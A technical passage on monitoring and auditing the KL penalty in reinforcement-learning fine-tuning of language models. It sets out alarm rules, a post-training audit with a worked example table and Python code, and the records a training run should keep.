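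OpenRLHF's example command for math training uses a coefficient of 0.00001 and allows completions of up to 64,000 tokens. A completion that diverged by 100 nats would lose 0.001 points to the penalty, compared with the 1 point given for a correct answer.

A small weighted penalty can also come from a large coefficient, because a strong penalty keeps the KL low. In the earlier example of a prompt that the reference answers correctly one time in five, the best policy at β = 10 has a KL of 0.001 nats and a weighted penalty of 0.01. At β = 0.001, the KL is 1.61 nats and the weighted penalty is 0.0016. Both weighted penalties are small, but the first policy is held close to the reference while the second is almost unconstrained. An alarm for a weak penalty therefore needs a limit on the KL too. For example, the developer could set the alarm before the run to go off if the KL exceeds 20 nats per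 completion while the weighted penalty is below 5% of the typical difference in reward.

Another alarm follows from the objective itself. The reference policy has a KL of zero, so its penalised reward is just its average reward. The best policy can't do worse than that, which means its weighted penalty can't exceed its gain in average reward:

β · KL ≤ average reward now − average reward of the reference

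Suppose β is 0.05, the KL is 20 nats per completion, and the average reward has risen from 0.3 to 0.8. The weighted penalty is 1.0 and the gain is 0.5, so the policy scores lower on its own objective than it did before training. The penalty may briefly exceed the gain because of noise, but if the KL keeps climbing past that point, the penalty's gradient is probably missing or wrong. This is one of the few signs of k1 in the loss that can appear in an ordinary log, and it appears only if β is large enough. If the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, the gain needs the same division before the comparison.

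The software can also raise an alarm if the KL is exactly zero on a later batch, if the average of k1 is more than three standard errors below zero, or if β changes when nobody planned a change.

### An audit of the finished model

After training, a developer can measure the KL again without relying on the trainer. The audit requires the final model, the intended reference loaded from its original files, and a set of prompts. The final model generates a completion for each prompt at temperature 1, with no top-k, top-p or minimum length. One program then computes the log-probability of each completion token under both models.

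Here are results for eight prompts:

| Completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 120 | 80 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 60 | 240 |
| Summed log-ratio | 3.1 | 0.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The log-ratios add up to 24, so the estimated KL is 3.0 nats per completion. Their standard deviation is 2.78, and dividing it by √8 gives a standard error of 0.98. Dividing 24 by the total of 1,200 tokens gives 0.020 nats per token. The standard error of that figure has to treat each completion as one observation, because the log-ratios of tokens in the same completion aren't independent. This code does both calculations:

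```python
k = ((policy_lp - ref_lp) * mask).sum(-1)   # mask keeps completion tokens only
n = mask.sum(-1)
kl_seq = k.mean()
se_seq = k.std() / len(k) ** 0.5
kl_tok = k.sum() / n.sum()
se_tok = (k - kl_tok * n).std() / len(k) ** 0.5 / n.float().mean()
```

For the table, `se_tok` is 0.0044. Eight prompts are too few for a real audit. With 800 prompts and the same spread, the standard error per completion would be about 0.10. If there are several completions per prompt, the developer should average their values within each prompt before computing the standard error.

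The KL from the audit should roughly match the last KL in the log, after allowing for differences in units and prompts. If the log shows 0.004 nats per token and the audit gives 0.020, the trainer may have measured the distance from a different reference, such as a checkpoint from a restart. The audit reveals this because it loads the original files.

An auditor can also sample from the reference and average the log-ratios with their sign reversed. This estimates the forward KL, which reveals behaviour the policy has abandoned. The auditor can also use prompts unlike those in training to measure how far the policy moved where the penalty never applied. For example, a model trained only on math problems might be close to its reference on math but much further from it in ordinary conversation.

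Even a precise audit usually can't show why the KL is high or low. A policy may be 3 nats from its reference because a penalty kept it close, or because an unpenalised run had a small learning rate or stopped early. A policy at 50 nats may have been trained with a correctly implemented penalty whose coefficient was too small to matter.

When β is large, the audit can sometimes rule out a working penalty. At the optimum, if one completion earns one more point of reward than another for the same prompt, its log-ratio is 1/β higher. This difference starts at zero and should approach 1/β from below during training. If β is 1 and correct answers earn one point more than wrong answers to the same prompts, but have log-ratios 6 nats higher, the policy has gone far past the optimum and the effective coefficient is closer to 0.17. The comparison holds for the reverse KL and unscaled rewards. The check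 is useless at β = 0.001, where the limit is 1,000 nats.

### What a run should record

Other people can repeat these checks only if enough records of the run are saved. The person who replied in the forum thread could work out the coefficient because the user had posted the script, the package versions and the whole log. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* describes a more systematic record. Each run saves its metrics, a summary of every trajectory with its rewards, and `code.diff`, which contains the uncommitted code changes at the start of training. The diff is useful only with the commit it applies to.

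For the KL penalty, the record should include:

- the settings that the trainer actually used, the library versions, the commit and the diff;
- the path and checksum of the reference weights, the tokeniser, the chat template and the adapter active during the reference pass;
- every restart, with the checkpoint it loaded and the reference it used afterwards;
- β, the unweighted KL, the loss, the average reward, the spread of rewards and the completion length at each step, with the KL estimator and its units;
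- a few batches of token IDs with the log-probabilities from the generator, the policy and the reference;
- the results of the tests before training, including the matched runs;
- the prompts, random seeds, sampling settings and standard errors of the final audit.

A developer may have to configure a run to save checkpoints and samples. In verl, `trainer.save_freq` is −1 by default, so a run saves no checkpoints and leaves a KL curve but no model to audit. `trainer.rollout_data_dir`, the folder for saved samples, has no default value.
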